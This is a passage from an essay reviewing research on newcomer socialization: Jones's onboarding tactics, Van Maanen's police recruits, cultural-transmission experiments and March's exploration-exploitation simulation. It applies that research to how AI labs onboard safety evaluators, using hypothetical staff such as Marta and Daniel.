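The larger tests followed British managers. West's *Role innovation in the world of work* (1987) was a longitudinal study of job change among 1,700 men and women. Discretion consistently predicted the role innovation they reported after a move, in line with the theory. So did growth needs, the wish for work that stretches and develops a person. Managers who had innovated in their previous role were also more likely to report innovating in the new one.

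That last result suggests that people bring some of their role orientation with them to a new job, so onboarding doesn't account for all of it. The finding could partly reflect how people answer questionnaires, since someone who describes herself as an innovator on one may do so on the next regardless of what she has done at work. But if the carry-over is real, a lab that wants evaluators who change things should look at what candidates changed in their last job.

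West also found that role innovation was correlated with personal change and with satisfaction, and inferred that people who take opportunities to innovate can also adapt themselves. So the two axes, though separate in principle, were related among these managers. The academic in the table is therefore a more typical innovator than the security engineer, who changes the job without changing herself.

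The theory fit new hires much less well. Black and Ashford (1995) tested its main predictors on people who had just joined an organization, and found that discretion and novelty had little effect on how much people changed themselves or their jobs. The need for control and the need for feedback affected only how much people changed themselves, although wanting control is supposed to lead people to change their jobs. Two of the onboarding tactics had an effect. The choice between investiture and divestiture affected self-change, which fits Nicholson's reasoning, and the choice between a fixed and a variable timetable affected job change. Black and Ashford concluded that the variables earlier theorists had proposed may be only moderate predictors.

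The results may differ because the studies involved different kinds of participants. *Managerial Job Change* (Nicholson and West, 1988) describes middle and senior managers as one of the most influential segments of society. A manager with discretion can rearrange a department, while a new hire with formal discretion may still not know what is safe to change or whom to ask. If this explains the difference, the results for new hires are the better guide to most safety hires, and giving newcomers discretion will do less than a lab might hope. The exception would be a senior researcher hired to lead a team.

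People with little discretion in their jobs sometimes still try to change them. In *Mismatches in work role transitions*, West and Rushton (1989) used questionnaires and diaries to study 145 student nurses, who had little freedom in their work, at different stages of training. Nurses with a strong desire for control were more likely to innovate in the role. They also reported more personal change, surprise and emotional frustration. West and Rushton suggest that people who are mismatched with their job try to change both themselves and the job, and that when low discretion hinders them, they become frustrated and think of quitting. Similarly, if a lab hired outspoken critics and gave them a fixed protocol, they might propose changes at first, but after a year or two many of those still there might be the ones who minded the protocol least.

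The nurses show why it matters whether a study counts attempts or results. Ashforth and Saks measured attempted and actual role innovation separately, surveying business graduates four months and ten months into the job. Structured onboarding was associated with less of both. The drop in attempts suggests that the graduates either saw less that needed changing or expected no good to come of trying. If only actual innovation had been lower, the explanation would probably have been that employers turned down the graduates' ideas. Similarly, a lab's executives might ignore memos from staff, or staff might never write them, which would be much harder for an outsider to notice.

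Many newcomers also have no inherited role to accept. West, Nicholson and Rees (1987), in *Transitions into newly created jobs*, surveyed 2,304 British managers and followed up 1,100 of them. Between 34% and 50% of their job moves were into posts that nobody had held before. The results generally supported Nicholson's predictions, though some of his concepts needed refining. They also suggested that theories of people seeking growth explain radical job changes better than theories of people coping with stress, which is in tension with the idea that newcomers mainly want to reduce their anxiety. In a new post, being "custodial" can only mean accepting the purpose set out by the manager or the job advertisement. Safety teams at fast-growing labs presumably create many such posts, and the first person in one helps define the role that the next person will inherit.

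Much of this research defines "role innovation" too broadly. West defined it as introducing significant new behaviors into a role. By that definition, Marta is a role innovator if she builds a harder suite, although Van Maanen and Schein would call her a content innovator. Jones's questionnaire likewise combines new procedures and new purposes into a single score. West thought that typologies of role innovation would be useful. Until researchers separate new procedures from new purposes, a finding that some condition increases role innovation may mean only that people improved their procedures.

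### Two people who are hard to classify

A lab pays a red-teamer to attack its own models and find what makes them misbehave. Suppose her manager expects a new kind of attack every week, and she produces one, as everyone who held the job before her did. She would score near the top on any questionnaire about new methods, but she has accepted both the job's purpose and its established method, which is constant invention.

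She does the work of a content innovator but has a custodian's attitude toward the job, and "orientation" was supposed to mean the attitude. A practical test is whether she would keep inventing new attacks if her manager stopped asking for them. If she wouldn't, she was complying all along. The real content innovator on that team might be a colleague who proposes running the same forty attacks on every model for a year, so that the lab can tell whether its models are getting safer. That colleague would seem dull and would probably have a hard time at the weekly meeting.

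This matters for frontier labs because they value innovation. Newcomers who report a lot of innovation there may only have learned what the lab rewards. The same may be true of Epstein's engineering group, where supervisors hired creative people and expected creativity from them. A better survey would ask newcomers which changes they had made that nobody else wanted.

The opposite case is an evaluator who wants to keep things as they are. He learned at his induction that no model launches until evaluators have had the finished version for two weeks. Management now wants to cut that to three days because competitors move faster. He refuses to go along, quotes the rule in meetings and takes his complaint to the board. He is custodial, since he guards a purpose and a method that he inherited, but he gives management more trouble than anyone else in the building.

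He is challenging the organization's strategy if its aims are whatever the current executives are pursuing. If its aims are instead those in its founding promises, the executives have departed from them, and he is defending the original strategy. The first reading is more useful here because a lab needs to know whether its people will dispute the direction its leaders have chosen, regardless of whether they defend a new alternative or an old one. On that reading, he is a custodian of his role but challenges the strategy, so he belongs at the top right of the table with the Marta who wrote to the chief executive.

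His case suggests a possible benefit of structured onboarding. A program that teaches newcomers to accept the rules as given would make them less likely to propose a better rule, but also less likely to give up a good one when management finds it inconvenient. That benefit depends on whether the newcomers think they were taught to protect safety or to do what management says.

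## What the studies found about structured onboarding and acceptance of the status quo

Most of the evidence linking structured onboarding to accepting a role as it stands builds on a single survey, which Gareth Jones published in the *Academy of Management Journal* as *Socialization Tactics, Self-Efficacy, and Newcomers' Adjustments to Organizations* (1986). Van Maanen and Schein had supplied a theory and many examples, but no measurements. Jones wrote a questionnaire to measure their six pairs of tactics, and in 2020 QIC-WD still called it the most common way to assess them.

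### Jones's survey of MBA graduates

Jones surveyed 102 MBA graduates before they started their jobs and again about five months after. The newcomers rated how well 30 statements about onboarding described their experience. One statement was that they had acquired much of their job knowledge "informally on a trial and error basis". A separate scale measured role orientation, from custodial (accepting the role as it is) at the low end to innovative at the high end.

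He sorted the tactics into three groups. Context tactics (collective or individual, formal or informal) concern the setting in which newcomers learn. Content tactics (sequential or random, fixed or variable) concern what newcomers know about the steps ahead and when those steps will happen. Social tactics (serial or disjunctive, investiture or divestiture) concern how insiders treat newcomers.

Jones also named the two ends of the scheme institutionalized and individualized socialization. Institutionalized socialization is collective, formal, sequential, fixed and serial, and it affirms the newcomer's identity. Individualized socialization is the opposite on all six counts. Jones expected institutionalized socialization to go with a custodial orientation and individualized socialization with an innovative one. His data supported this, as all six institutionalized tactics correlated negatively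 with an innovative orientation.

| Tactic | Correlation with innovative orientation | Shared variance | What Van Maanen and Schein predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | −.53 | 28% | Custodial |
| Sequential | −.52 | 27% | Custodial |
| Fixed | −.47 | 22% | Innovative |
| Collective | −.35 | 12% | Custodial |
| Investiture | −.30 | 9% | Innovative |
| Formal | −.28 | 8% | Custodial |

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other. Differences in serial onboarding therefore go along with 28% of the differences in orientation, and differences in formal onboarding with only about 8%. Suppose newcomers are split into halves on each measure. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of −.53 means that about 32 of every 100 newcomers in the more serial half are also in the more innovative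 half, compared with 68 of every 100 in the less serial half. For formal onboarding, the figures are 41 and 59, so both tendencies have many exceptions.

The percentages in the table add up to 106 because the tactics account for overlapping parts of the variation. For example, an employer that tells newcomers the steps will often tell them the dates too. The ranking is also uncertain. With 102 people, sampling error alone would allow a true correlation from about −.37 to −.66 for serial onboarding, and from about −.09 to −.45 for formal onboarding.

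Jones then used canonical analysis to find which groups of tactics went with which groups of outcomes. King and Sethi (1997) summarize his results in *A Re-Examination Of The Impact Of Socialization Practices On The Role Adjustment*. Serial, sequential, fixed and investiture tactics went with high job satisfaction and commitment, and with little role conflict or ambiguity. Individual, random, variable and disjunctive tactics went with an innovative orientation. Three of the six pairs of opposing tactics are split between these two groups, so much of what went with these graduates being comfortable in their jobs also went with less inclination to change those jobs.

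### What the orientation scale leaves out

The scale used to get these results has five items. Only one is about changing the mission or purpose of the role, and none is about the firm's strategy.

Suppose each item runs from one to five and the score is the average. A newcomer who has changed everything about her job except its purpose scores 4.2, close to the top, while one who has changed only the purpose scores 1.8, close to the bottom. Van Maanen and Schein would call the second newcomer a role innovator, the more radical of their two kinds of innovator, but on Jones's scale she looks like a custodian.

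Jones's correlations are therefore mostly evidence about content innovation. They suggest that structured onboarding goes with fewer changes to how people do their work. They provide little evidence about whether it goes with fewer challenges to the purpose of the work, and no direct evidence about whether newcomers dispute the firm's course. For example, a safety hire who changed no procedures but told the board to cancel the next model would get the lowest possible score on Jones's measure.

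Later studies mostly have the same problem. King and Sethi, for example, measured role orientation with four items from Jones. People who agreed with one item tended to agree with the others, but that doesn't show that the items measure the kind of innovation a lab would most want to know about.

### The dispute over timetables and affirmation

Jones expected both fixed timetables and investiture to discourage innovation, the opposite of what Van Maanen and Schein had predicted. His position fits uncertainty reduction theory, since a newcomer who knows when her next move will come, and whose colleagues like her as she is, has less reason to look for her own answers. Both of his correlations were negative, at −.47 and −.30, which appears to support his prediction.

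That verdict may be premature, because the tactics overlap. In King and Sethi's data, sequential tactics correlated most with fixed ones, and serial tactics with investiture. Fixed timetables could go with custodial behavior only because employers that set dates also set steps, and the steps cause the behavior. King and Sethi's statistical model considered all six tactics together, which is roughly like comparing newcomers who differ in their timetables but are alike in the other tactics. Neither fixed timetables nor investiture had a detectable effect on role orientation in either direction. This weakens Jones's case against the original predictions, though it doesn't support them either.

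Epstein's study of engineers at a computer firm partly supports each side. The engineers had no fixed timetables and seemed innovative, as Jones would expect. But their supervisors also affirmed who they were, which Jones would expect to make them more custodial.

The two theories predict different behavior from Marta, the evaluator whose manager praises her criticism but won't tell her when she will lead a project. Van Maanen and Schein's theory predicts that the praise will free her to question how things are done and that the uncertain wait will make her cautious. Jones's theory predicts that the praise will make her content with the job as it stands and that the wait will leave her to find her own way. Because the evidence is so divided, neither the praise nor the wait is a good basis for predicting what she will do.

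### Whether confident newcomers resist

Jones also examined self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do what a task requires. He found that institutionalized tactics produced a stronger custodial orientation in newcomers with low self-efficacy. This is probably because people who doubt they can do the job rely on whatever guidance they get, while more confident people can take the same course and keep their own ideas about how to work.

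If the finding holds, a structured program poses less risk for a lab that recruits experienced researchers than for one that recruits new graduates. But the finding comes from comparing subgroups within a small sample. If Jones divided the graduates evenly, each group had about fifty people. With groups that small, only a wide gap between two correlations, such as −.20 in one group and −.55 in the other, would be statistically significant. Significant gaps in small samples tend to overstate the true difference.

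Jones measured confidence about tasks, which also differs from confidence about voicing disagreement. An engineer may be certain she can build a better test but have no idea whether she is entitled to say the company should delay a launch.

Later researchers have often treated confidence as a result of onboarding. Bauer, Bodner and colleagues (2007), in *Newcomer adjustment during organizational socialization*, pooled 70 samples and found general support for a model in which tactics affect self-efficacy, role clarity and social acceptance, which in turn affect outcomes such as performance and turnover. King and Sethi, by contrast, found that the tactics had no direct effect on self-efficacy. But formal and fixed tactics brought newcomers closer to one another, and newcomers who were closer had lower self-efficacy. King and Sethi had expected this link between closeness and lower self-efficacy,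 reasoning that people take less credit for successes they achieve with help.

These results leave two possibilities. Structured onboarding may give people the confidence to later depart from what it taught them, or a close cohort may leave each member a little less sure of herself and so readier to accept the job as the organization defines it. Jones's study can't distinguish between them because he treated self-efficacy as something newcomers brought with them.

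### Later tests of the link

Allen and Meyer (1990) repeated Jones's test with 132 newcomers and followed them for a year. According to King and Sethi's summary, Allen and Meyer replicated his findings, but only the choice between serial and disjunctive onboarding helped predict role orientation after twelve months. Timetables and investiture both helped predict commitment at six months, but only investiture did at twelve.

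Ashforth and Saks improved the measures of investiture and role innovation before surveying business graduates. Graduates with more institutionalized onboarding reported less innovation and identified more strongly with their employer. The stronger identification may be more relevant to safety hires than the lower innovation, because someone who sees the lab as part of who she is might find it harder to believe that it is making a serious mistake. The study did not test this.

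King and Sethi's 1997 study probably has the newcomers most like safety hires. It covered 160 professionals with extensive training and non-routine work at 51 high-technology firms around one American city. They worked in finance, marketing, production engineering, and research and development, and had been with their firms for an average of 14.7 months. When all six tactics were in the model together, only sequential onboarding predicted role orientation. Newcomers who had gone through more clearly defined stages were less innovative, with a path coefficient (the model's estimate of the strength of the link) of −.34.

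For *The Impact of Socialization on the Role Adjustment of Information Systems Professionals*, King and Sethi (1998) surveyed 160 newly hired information systems staff in five cities. Institutionalized tactics were again associated with a custodial orientation, and individualized tactics with an innovative one.

| Study | Newcomers | What went with a custodial orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | 102 MBA graduates | Each of the six tactics when examined separately |
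| Allen and Meyer | 132 newcomers followed for a year | Only serial onboarding at twelve months |
| Ashforth and Saks | Business graduates at four and ten months | The institutionalized tactics as a cluster |
| King and Sethi, 1997 | 160 professionals at 51 high-technology firms | Only sequential onboarding |
| King and Sethi, 1998 | 160 information systems staff in five cities | Institutionalized tactics in general |

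Researchers who treat the tactics as a package repeatedly find a link between structured onboarding and acceptance of the status quo, but they get different answers when they try to find out which tactic is responsible. If two tactics usually occur together, their separate effects are hard to estimate, and small chance differences between samples can make one tactic seem responsible for nearly all of the combined effect. Serial onboarding might appear responsible in one sample and sequential onboarding in the next, even if both matter equally everywhere. So the evidence for an overall tendency is reasonably good, but the evidence that any particular tactic is responsible is poor.

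*Socialization tactics and newcomer adjustment* (Saks, Uggerslev and Fassina, 2007) pooled the results of 30 articles and also found that institutionalized tactics were associated with a custodial role orientation. Pooling reduces the influence of any one odd sample, but it can't correct the several weaknesses that most of these samples share.

### How much the computer firm adds

Epstein's interviews with thirteen supervisors supported six of seven predictions. The interviews are not strong independent confirmation of the surveys, partly because she never measured how much any newcomer innovated.

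She selected the firm because it was innovative, then asked whether its practices were those the theory associates with innovation. Without a conventional firm for comparison, we can't tell whether the practices were related to its innovativeness. A less innovative computer company growing at the same speed might also have hired people one at a time, trained them on the job and left them to work out their careers.

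One of the six successes also depends on a debatable classification. Epstein classed the group as disjunctive, meaning that newcomers had no role models, although some had official mentors. She acknowledged that the mentors might count as role models, but gave more weight to the firm's rapid growth, which left few people with enough experience to pass on an established way of working. Someone else could reasonably have classed the group as serial, and the prediction would then have failed. Epstein conducted and analyzed all the interviews herself, so nobody checked how often a second reader would have agreed with her.

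Her study is more useful for what it reveals about hiring, which bears on whether onboarding causes innovation at all.

### Does onboarding cause the difference?

In most of this research, the same person reports both the onboarding and the innovation, which can make the two look correlated when they aren't. The usual worry is that happy employees may rate everything favorably, but that bias would probably work against Jones's finding, because the correlations he observed are negative. A cheerful newcomer would tend to say both that experienced colleagues helped her and that she had improved her job, which would make the correlation more positive.

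A more serious problem is that people's self-image may shape their answers. Someone who likes to think of herself as independent may remember that nobody taught her anything and that she transformed the job, while a colleague with the same mentor and duties may remember a lot of help and only modest changes. Answers like these would produce Jones's correlation even if the firm had treated both people the same way. QIC-WD similarly advises against using the scale where an employer's practices are standardized and already known, because the answers could suggest variation that isn't there.

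King and Sethi checked for this kind of distortion in 1997 by looking for a single factor that dominated all the answers. The largest factor accounted for 28% of the variance, and they concluded there was no cause for concern. That is mildly reassuring, but newcomers' self-image could affect the few items that matter here without dominating the whole questionnaire. King and Sethi also telephoned sixteen of the firms and learned that ten had institutionalized programs, while six trained people informally or individually. The field needs more information like this from people other than the newcomers. The firms' descriptions would be even more useful if researchers compared them with supervisors' accounts of what each newcomer had changed.

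Another possibility is that innovators seek out firms with loose onboarding, or that those firms recruit them. The supervisors in Epstein's study described something close to this. They selected for creativity, and one suspected that many recruits "sort of already are part of the culture" when they arrive. Newcomers at such a firm might innovate just as much after six weeks of classroom training.

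Repeated surveys help with other problems but don't solve this one. Ashforth and Saks could see whether onboarding at four months was correlated with innovation at ten months, but the graduates and their employers had chosen each other before the first questionnaire. A better study would control for how much people had innovated in their previous jobs, since West found that British managers who had innovated in one role tended to report innovating in the next.

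The type of job might also affect both how structured the onboarding is and how much newcomers innovate. An employer can write a step-by-step program for work it understands well, which often leaves little to change, but it can't write one for a job that nobody has held before. King and Sethi read research by West and colleagues as showing that people who enter newly created jobs tend to get individual, informal, random and disjunctive onboarding, and that these tactics encourage them to innovate. But a new job would require innovation however the employer introduced people to it. King and Sethi also suggested that the nature of the task might affect role orientation, because some tasks allow more innovation than others.

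Their 1998 study partly addresses this concern. Everyone in it worked in information systems, and the link still appeared, so it can't be due simply to differences between occupations such as accounting and research. But information systems includes both people who answer support calls and people who design new databases, and they probably differ in their training and their freedom to change things. The same caution applies within a lab, where safety hires include both evaluators who run a mature test suite and researchers who are asked to invent a way to detect deception.

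Early departures could also distort the results. King and Sethi's newcomers had stayed for more than a year on average, and Ashforth and Saks found that newcomers whose onboarding was more individualized were more likely to intend to quit. If the people who struggle under loose onboarding leave early, the survey respondents will mostly be those who coped. They may well have been the most confident and inventive of the original group, and if so, the results would exaggerate how much innovation loose onboarding produces.

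An employer could address most of these objections by randomly assigning newcomers to different kinds of onboarding and having people who don't know the assignments judge what each newcomer has changed. QIC-WD concluded in 2020 that nobody had yet shown that the tactics directly cause changes in newcomers' adjustment, and called for experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as Jones's smallest correlation, researchers would need about a hundred newcomers, which is manageable for a large company but difficult for a safety team.

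It seems more likely than not that structured onboarding has some effect of its own, because there is a plausible mechanism and the link appears in several samples and within one profession. But hiring, job design and self-image probably account for part of the correlation, so the true effect is likely to be smaller than Jones's larger figures.

### When innovation comes from confusion

Individualized onboarding has drawbacks that make innovation scores harder to interpret. Studies by Jones, by Ashforth and Saks, and by King and Sethi all found that newcomers whose onboarding was less structured reported more role ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about their duties and authority. Role conflict, meaning incompatible demands, also tended to be higher. Ashforth and Saks also found more symptoms of stress.

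Some of what looks like innovation may therefore be improvisation. A newcomer whose manager never explains the job has to work it out herself, and may truthfully report that she has changed the procedures and redefined her duties, even if she had no objection to the old procedures or never learned what they were. For example, a safety hire might design a new test only because nobody told her about the existing one, and the lab may then be unable to compare its new model with the last.

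Ambiguity could also make it harder to object. To challenge a launch, an evaluator has to know when the company will decide, who decides, and whether her job includes giving an opinion. A newcomer who doesn't know these things may have strong views but miss the meeting where the decision is made. She could still score as highly innovative on Jones's scale because she had reshaped her own role.

On the other hand, people may need a little ambiguity to redefine a role, since a job description that settles every question leaves them no room to do so. The surveys don't show how much ambiguity is useful, because they mostly test for straight-line relationships, in which more structure always goes with less innovation. If a moderate amount of structure worked best, as Epstein's argument about anxiety implies, these tests could easily miss it.

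Ashforth and Saks found one apparent benefit of loose onboarding besides innovation. Graduates who had more of it rated their own performance higher. They may have performed better, but people who had to work everything out alone may also be prouder of the result, or may have had less feedback to correct their opinion of themselves.

### What structure does for newcomers

Many more studies examine the benefits of structured onboarding than its relationship with innovation. For their 2025 review, Bauer and colleagues identified 256 studies and included 183 in the meta-analysis. Institutionalized tactics, taken as one package, correlated between .24 and .40 with the review's four measures of early adjustment. The standard they adopted counts anything above .26 as large, which makes most of these correlations large, along with all six of Jones's correlations with role orientation.

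Of the three groups of tactics, social tactics, which cover role models and affirmation, had the largest correlations, from .29 to .47. Correlations for content tactics, which cover steps and timetables, ranged from .23 for task mastery to .43 for role clarity. Context tactics, which involve training newcomers as a group away from the regular staff, generally had the smallest correlations. Their correlation with task mastery was only .10, so they account for about 1% of the differences in how well newcomers feel they can do the job. Their correlation with social acceptance was higher, especially in individualistic countries such as the United States, where it was .35, compared with .13 in more collectivist ones.

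When Bauer and colleagues accounted for newcomers' personalities, information seeking and support from insiders, structured tactics were still associated with greater acceptance, clarity and mastery, most strongly with clarity. Through these, the tactics were indirectly linked to job satisfaction, commitment and performance as rated by other people. The performance result contrasts with the graduates' higher ratings of themselves after loose onboarding, but other people's ratings are probably the better guide.

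Neither their model nor the 2007 meta-analysis includes role orientation as an outcome. Both reviews were meant to explain successful adjustment, and for many jobs their outcomes are sensible measures of success. But a manager who relied on them would see the gains from structure and miss the possible loss of innovation that Jones found. The omission may hardly matter in a program for payroll clerks, but role orientation is one of the main things to weigh when hiring people to find fault with the company.

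The trade-off between adjustment and innovation is hardest to avoid with serial onboarding, in which newcomers learn from an experienced colleague. It is one of the social tactics, the group with the strongest links to adjustment. In Jones's survey, it also had the strongest link to a custodial orientation, and in Allen and Meyer's it was the only tactic that still predicted orientation after a year. A lab could cancel its induction course without losing much task mastery, but it would probably gain little innovation. If it took away the experienced colleague, its safety hires might innovate more, but more of them might also not know how to do the job.

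## Learning the job from incumbents

An experienced colleague can explain in a week what a newcomer might otherwise spend months working out. The colleague also shows the newcomer, often without either noticing, what people in the job don't do. In Jones's survey, serial socialization was the tactic most strongly linked to a custodial orientation. Marta's first months with Daniel suggest how such a link could arise.

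### What Daniel passes on

Marta needs a format for her first report, so she opens one of Daniel's and replaces his numbers with hers. His reports end with the scores and make no recommendation about the launch, so hers does the same, even though she hasn't decided that evaluators should stay out of launch decisions.

In her second report, Marta adds a sentence saying that the scores worry her. Daniel deletes it and kindly explains that executives stop reading reports that contain opinions. He may well be right, but Marta has never met the executives, so she can't tell.

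He also tells stories, including one about a former evaluator who took an objection over the manager's head and now works on billing software. Daniel only means to amuse her, but a story about what happened to one person can easily become a rule about what everyone should do. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* describes experiments in which people passed short texts along chains of four. One text described an island where purple berries were poisonous to some of the inhabitants. New norms emerged in the retelling. Stories about old launches at a lab may change in a similar way, from "she objected and it went badly" to "evaluators don't object".

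Marta also needs Daniel's approval, since he will probably help decide when she is ready to lead an evaluation. Disagreeing with him is therefore riskier for her than disagreeing with a stranger. It would be less risky if someone else could vouch for her work.

Suppose instead that Daniel had left before Marta arrived, making her onboarding disjunctive. Nobody would correct her, and she wouldn't need his approval, but she could still find his old reports and copy them. Levitt and March (1988) argued that an organization's routines can survive considerable turnover because they don't depend on the people who carry them out. Routines make "the lessons, but not the history" available to people who weren't there. Marta would know that reports contain no recommendations, but not whether a lawyer had insisted on leaving them out, an executive had once lost his temper, or Daniel disliked writing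 them.

A newcomer who can't ask a predecessor about an old routine may therefore follow it more rigidly. If Daniel tells Marta that the format dates from when a separate committee, which no longer exists, made the recommendations, she has a reason to change it. Some mentors probably make newcomers more independent this way.

### Police recruits in Union City

*Police Socialization* (Van Maanen, 1972), the best-known study of newcomers learning from incumbents, followed police recruits. Van Maanen found getting access the hardest part. He negotiated with more than twenty American departments for over a year, and most refused. The one that agreed served a metropolitan area of more than a million people, which he called Union City. He joined a recruit class at its academy, then spent about three months in the back seats of patrol cars, watching recruits work with the experienced officers who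 trained them.

He also gave questionnaires to all 136 recruits in four classes, once a month for five months. The classes were at different stages, so together their answers covered most of the first year. Recruits spent twelve weeks at the academy under harsh discipline, then six weeks on patrol with an experienced patrolman called the field training officer, before getting a permanent partner.

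To measure motivation, Van Maanen's questionnaire had recruits rate how likely it was that working especially hard at an activity, such as investigation or community relations, would bring a given result, such as a favorable response from the sergeant. Recruits also rated how much they wanted each result. Van Maanen multiplied the two ratings for each of 35 activity-result pairs, then combined the products. A recruit who badly wanted the sergeant's approval but thought hard work wouldn't earn it would therefore get a low score.

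The police recruits' motivation started high and fell quickly. They still wanted the rewards about as much as before, but they no longer expected hard work to bring a good response from the department, their supervisors, the public or their fellow officers. Personal satisfaction was the only reward they still expected from it. By the sixth month their attitudes were close to those of patrolmen with two years' experience, and their outlook had become "lay low, don't make waves".

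This change is narrower than a loss of idealism. A safety hire could go through it and still care as much as ever about catching a dangerous model, but have concluded that nobody will thank her for it. An outsider who saw her stop speaking up might assume that her colleagues had changed her views.

In December 1970, Van Maanen asked the recruits' sergeants to rate their performance. The table shows how those ratings correlated with the attitudes recruits had reported at each stage. Commitment here means loyalty to the department and willingness to make an effort for it.

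| Months in the department | Recruits | Correlation of motivation with rating | Correlation of commitment with rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | +.36 | +.05 |
| 1 | 30 | +.21 | +.24 |
| 2 | 62 | +.17 | +.23 |
| 3 | 72 | −.06 | +.30 |
| 4 | 70 | +.04 | +.30 |
| 5 | 68 | −.09 | +.32 |
| 6 | 60 | −.22 | +.27 |
| 7 | 32 | −.41 | +.21 |

Sergeants gave better ratings to recruits who had arrived keen, but by the seventh month they rated the least motivated highest. They also tended to favor recruits loyal to the department. According to *Socialization and Occupational Communities*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on Van Maanen's 1975 version of the study, colleagues thought officers who showed initiative created more work and risk for others.

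The change from +.36 to −.41 is too large to be due to chance alone, but it doesn't show that the same recruits fell out of favor. Each class answered the survey for only five consecutive months, so the recruits measured on entry can't be the ones measured at month seven, and the classes may have differed in other ways. Response rates also fell from 90% to 57% over the five rounds, although those who stopped answering had reported similar attitudes to those who continued.

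Van Maanen attributed much of this to the experienced officers. He argued that police behavior stayed stable from one generation to the next because patrolmen trained patrolmen, whatever the academy taught. One veteran's advice was to "forget everything you've learned in the academy" and take it easy. When some recruits returned to the academy after their weeks on patrol, Van Maanen saw little sign that they recovered their earlier attitudes, and most were eager to leave again.

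But motivation began to fall at the academy, before the recruits had a field training officer. A recruit who arrived a minute late or relaxed in his seat could get a demerit, which might mean an extra day's work or a long essay on the importance of a neat appearance. Classmates protected one another under a "no rat" rule. The recruits were already learning that attention from the department usually meant punishment. The veterans may have stated a lesson the recruits had partly worked out, and given them a respectable reason to act on it.

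Van Maanen didn't measure the training officers' attitudes, so he couldn't check whether recruits with an enthusiastic officer stayed enthusiastic. That would be the most direct test of whether mentors pass on their outlook, and a lab with twenty or thirty mentors could run a rough version.

### A norm that outlasted the people who started it

In a police department, punishments, paperwork and public hostility push recruits in the same direction as the veterans do. *Roles of cultural transmission experiments* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) describes a 1961 laboratory experiment by Jacobs and Campbell that removed those other pressures. In a completely dark room, a stationary point of light seems to drift by a few centimeters. People in a group said aloud how far they thought the light had moved. At first the group included confederates, who worked for the experimenters and gave greatly exaggerated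 figures, and the real participants tended to follow them.

After each round of estimates, a newcomer replaced one member of the group, until all the confederates were gone. The remaining participants kept giving inflated estimates, and newcomers adopted them. Traces of the norm lasted about four or five more replacements. The estimates gradually shrank until they matched those of groups that had never had a confederate.

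Researchers call each replacement a generation, which makes the norm sound longer-lived than it was. In a group of four, three replacements after the last confederate left would be enough to remove everyone who had ever sat with one. The norm lasted slightly longer than that, so people were passing on something they had learned only secondhand. But each newcomer could see the light, and what they saw steadily lowered their estimates. Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone can't preserve an arbitrary tradition against such steady correction, and that beliefs that persist must have some value of their own.

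A later experiment suggests that inherited norms last longer when people are told they belong to an organization. In 1977, Zucker repeated the experiment with instructions that emphasized this membership. Mesoudi and Whiten report that the group then passed on the norm significantly more faithfully. The light and the task were the same, so people apparently accept an odd estimate more readily when it seems to be the organization's usual practice.

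The other condition is uncertainty about results. Caldwell and Eve (2014), in *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution*, paid people to build the tallest tower they could from spaghetti and modeling clay. Participants worked in chains of five, and each first saw photographs of the previous two towers. The experimenters had built the first towers themselves, using one of two designs. They falsely told half the chains that each tower would undergo structural tests before anyone measured it, and that a collapse would reduce the payment. People in these chains copied more. Their towers shared an average of 2.4 features with the ones they had seen, compared with 1.8 in the other chains. The original design was still recognizable in the work of later builders who had never seen it, but in the other chains it had disappeared. People copied both designs about equally well, although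 one led to shorter towers.

Jacobs and Campbell's conclusion that lasting beliefs must have some value may therefore hold only when people can see how things turn out. *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* likewise found that wasteful, ineffective practices can survive because they appeal to people, and noted that most experiments give participants unrealistically quick and accurate feedback.

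Safety work looks more like the towers with the supposed tests. If an evaluator persuades the lab to delay a launch, nobody learns what would have happened had it gone ahead on time. If she stays silent and nothing goes wrong, the model may have been safe or the lab may have been lucky. A habit like leaving recommendations out of reports could survive several complete changes of staff because there is so little evidence against it.

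### March's model of mutual learning

In these experiments, newcomers mostly learn from the group. But an organization can also learn from newcomers, and if it teaches them its own beliefs too quickly, they may have nothing left to contribute. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) examines this possibility with a computer simulation.

1. Reality consists of 30 questions, each with a correct answer of 1 or −1 that the computer chooses at random.
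2. Fifty members each start with a belief about every question. It can be 1, −1 or 0, which means no opinion, and all three are equally likely. On average, members are right about a third of the questions.
3. The organization also has a set of beliefs, which March calls its code. The code stands for what the rules, procedures and norms take to be true. It starts with no opinion about anything.
4. In each period, members learn from the code. Wherever the code has an opinion that differs from a member's, the member adopts the code's answer with probability *p*₁. This is the rate of socialization.
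5. In the same period, the code learns from the members who are right about more questions than it is. If most of them disagree with the code about a question, the code switches to their answer with probability 1 − (1 − *p*₂)^*k*. Here *k* is the number of these better-informed members who disagree with the code minus the number who don't, and *p*₂ is the rate at which the code learns from people.

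Members in March's model learn only from the code, and the code learns only from them, so nobody checks an answer against reality. The participants in the dark room could look at the light. Eventually all the members agree with the code about everything. If reality is stable, neither their beliefs nor the code changes after that, so the mistakes remain.

March found in a simulation that organizations that socialized people slowly ended up knowing more, especially if they were quick to update their code, the set of beliefs they teach members. Fast socialization helps members at first because the code is usually more accurate than the average member. But an organization can improve its code only by learning from members who disagree with it, and under fast socialization everyone soon agrees with it.

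### A small example

Suppose there are only four questions, and the code is wrong only about the fourth, which is whether models behave differently when they detect a test. All Marta's colleagues agree with the code, but Marta is right about all four questions. She is the only member with more right answers than the code, so *k* is 1 for the fourth question.

Suppose the code has a 50% chance of adopting her answer in each period (*p*₂ = 0.5). If socialization is fast (*p*₁ = 0.9), there is a 45% chance that she gives up her answer in the first period and the code doesn't adopt it, which leaves no one at the lab who knows the truth. There is a 5% chance that neither changes, in which case the same odds apply in the next period. If socialization is slow (*p*₁ = 0.1), the chance of losing her answer in the first period is only 5%, and the chance that neither changes is 45%.

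Over all the periods, the chance that the code adopts the right answer is *p*₂ ÷ [1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)].

| | Code learns slowly (*p*₂ = 0.1) | Code learns faster (*p*₂ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow socialization (*p*₁ = 0.1) | 53% | 91% |
| Fast socialization (*p*₁ = 0.9) | 11% | 53% |

Once the code has the right answer, Marta's colleagues learn it too. Marta makes no mistakes in this example, but in the full model the code can also copy errors from well-informed people, because it draws on those who know more overall, whether or not each of their beliefs is true.

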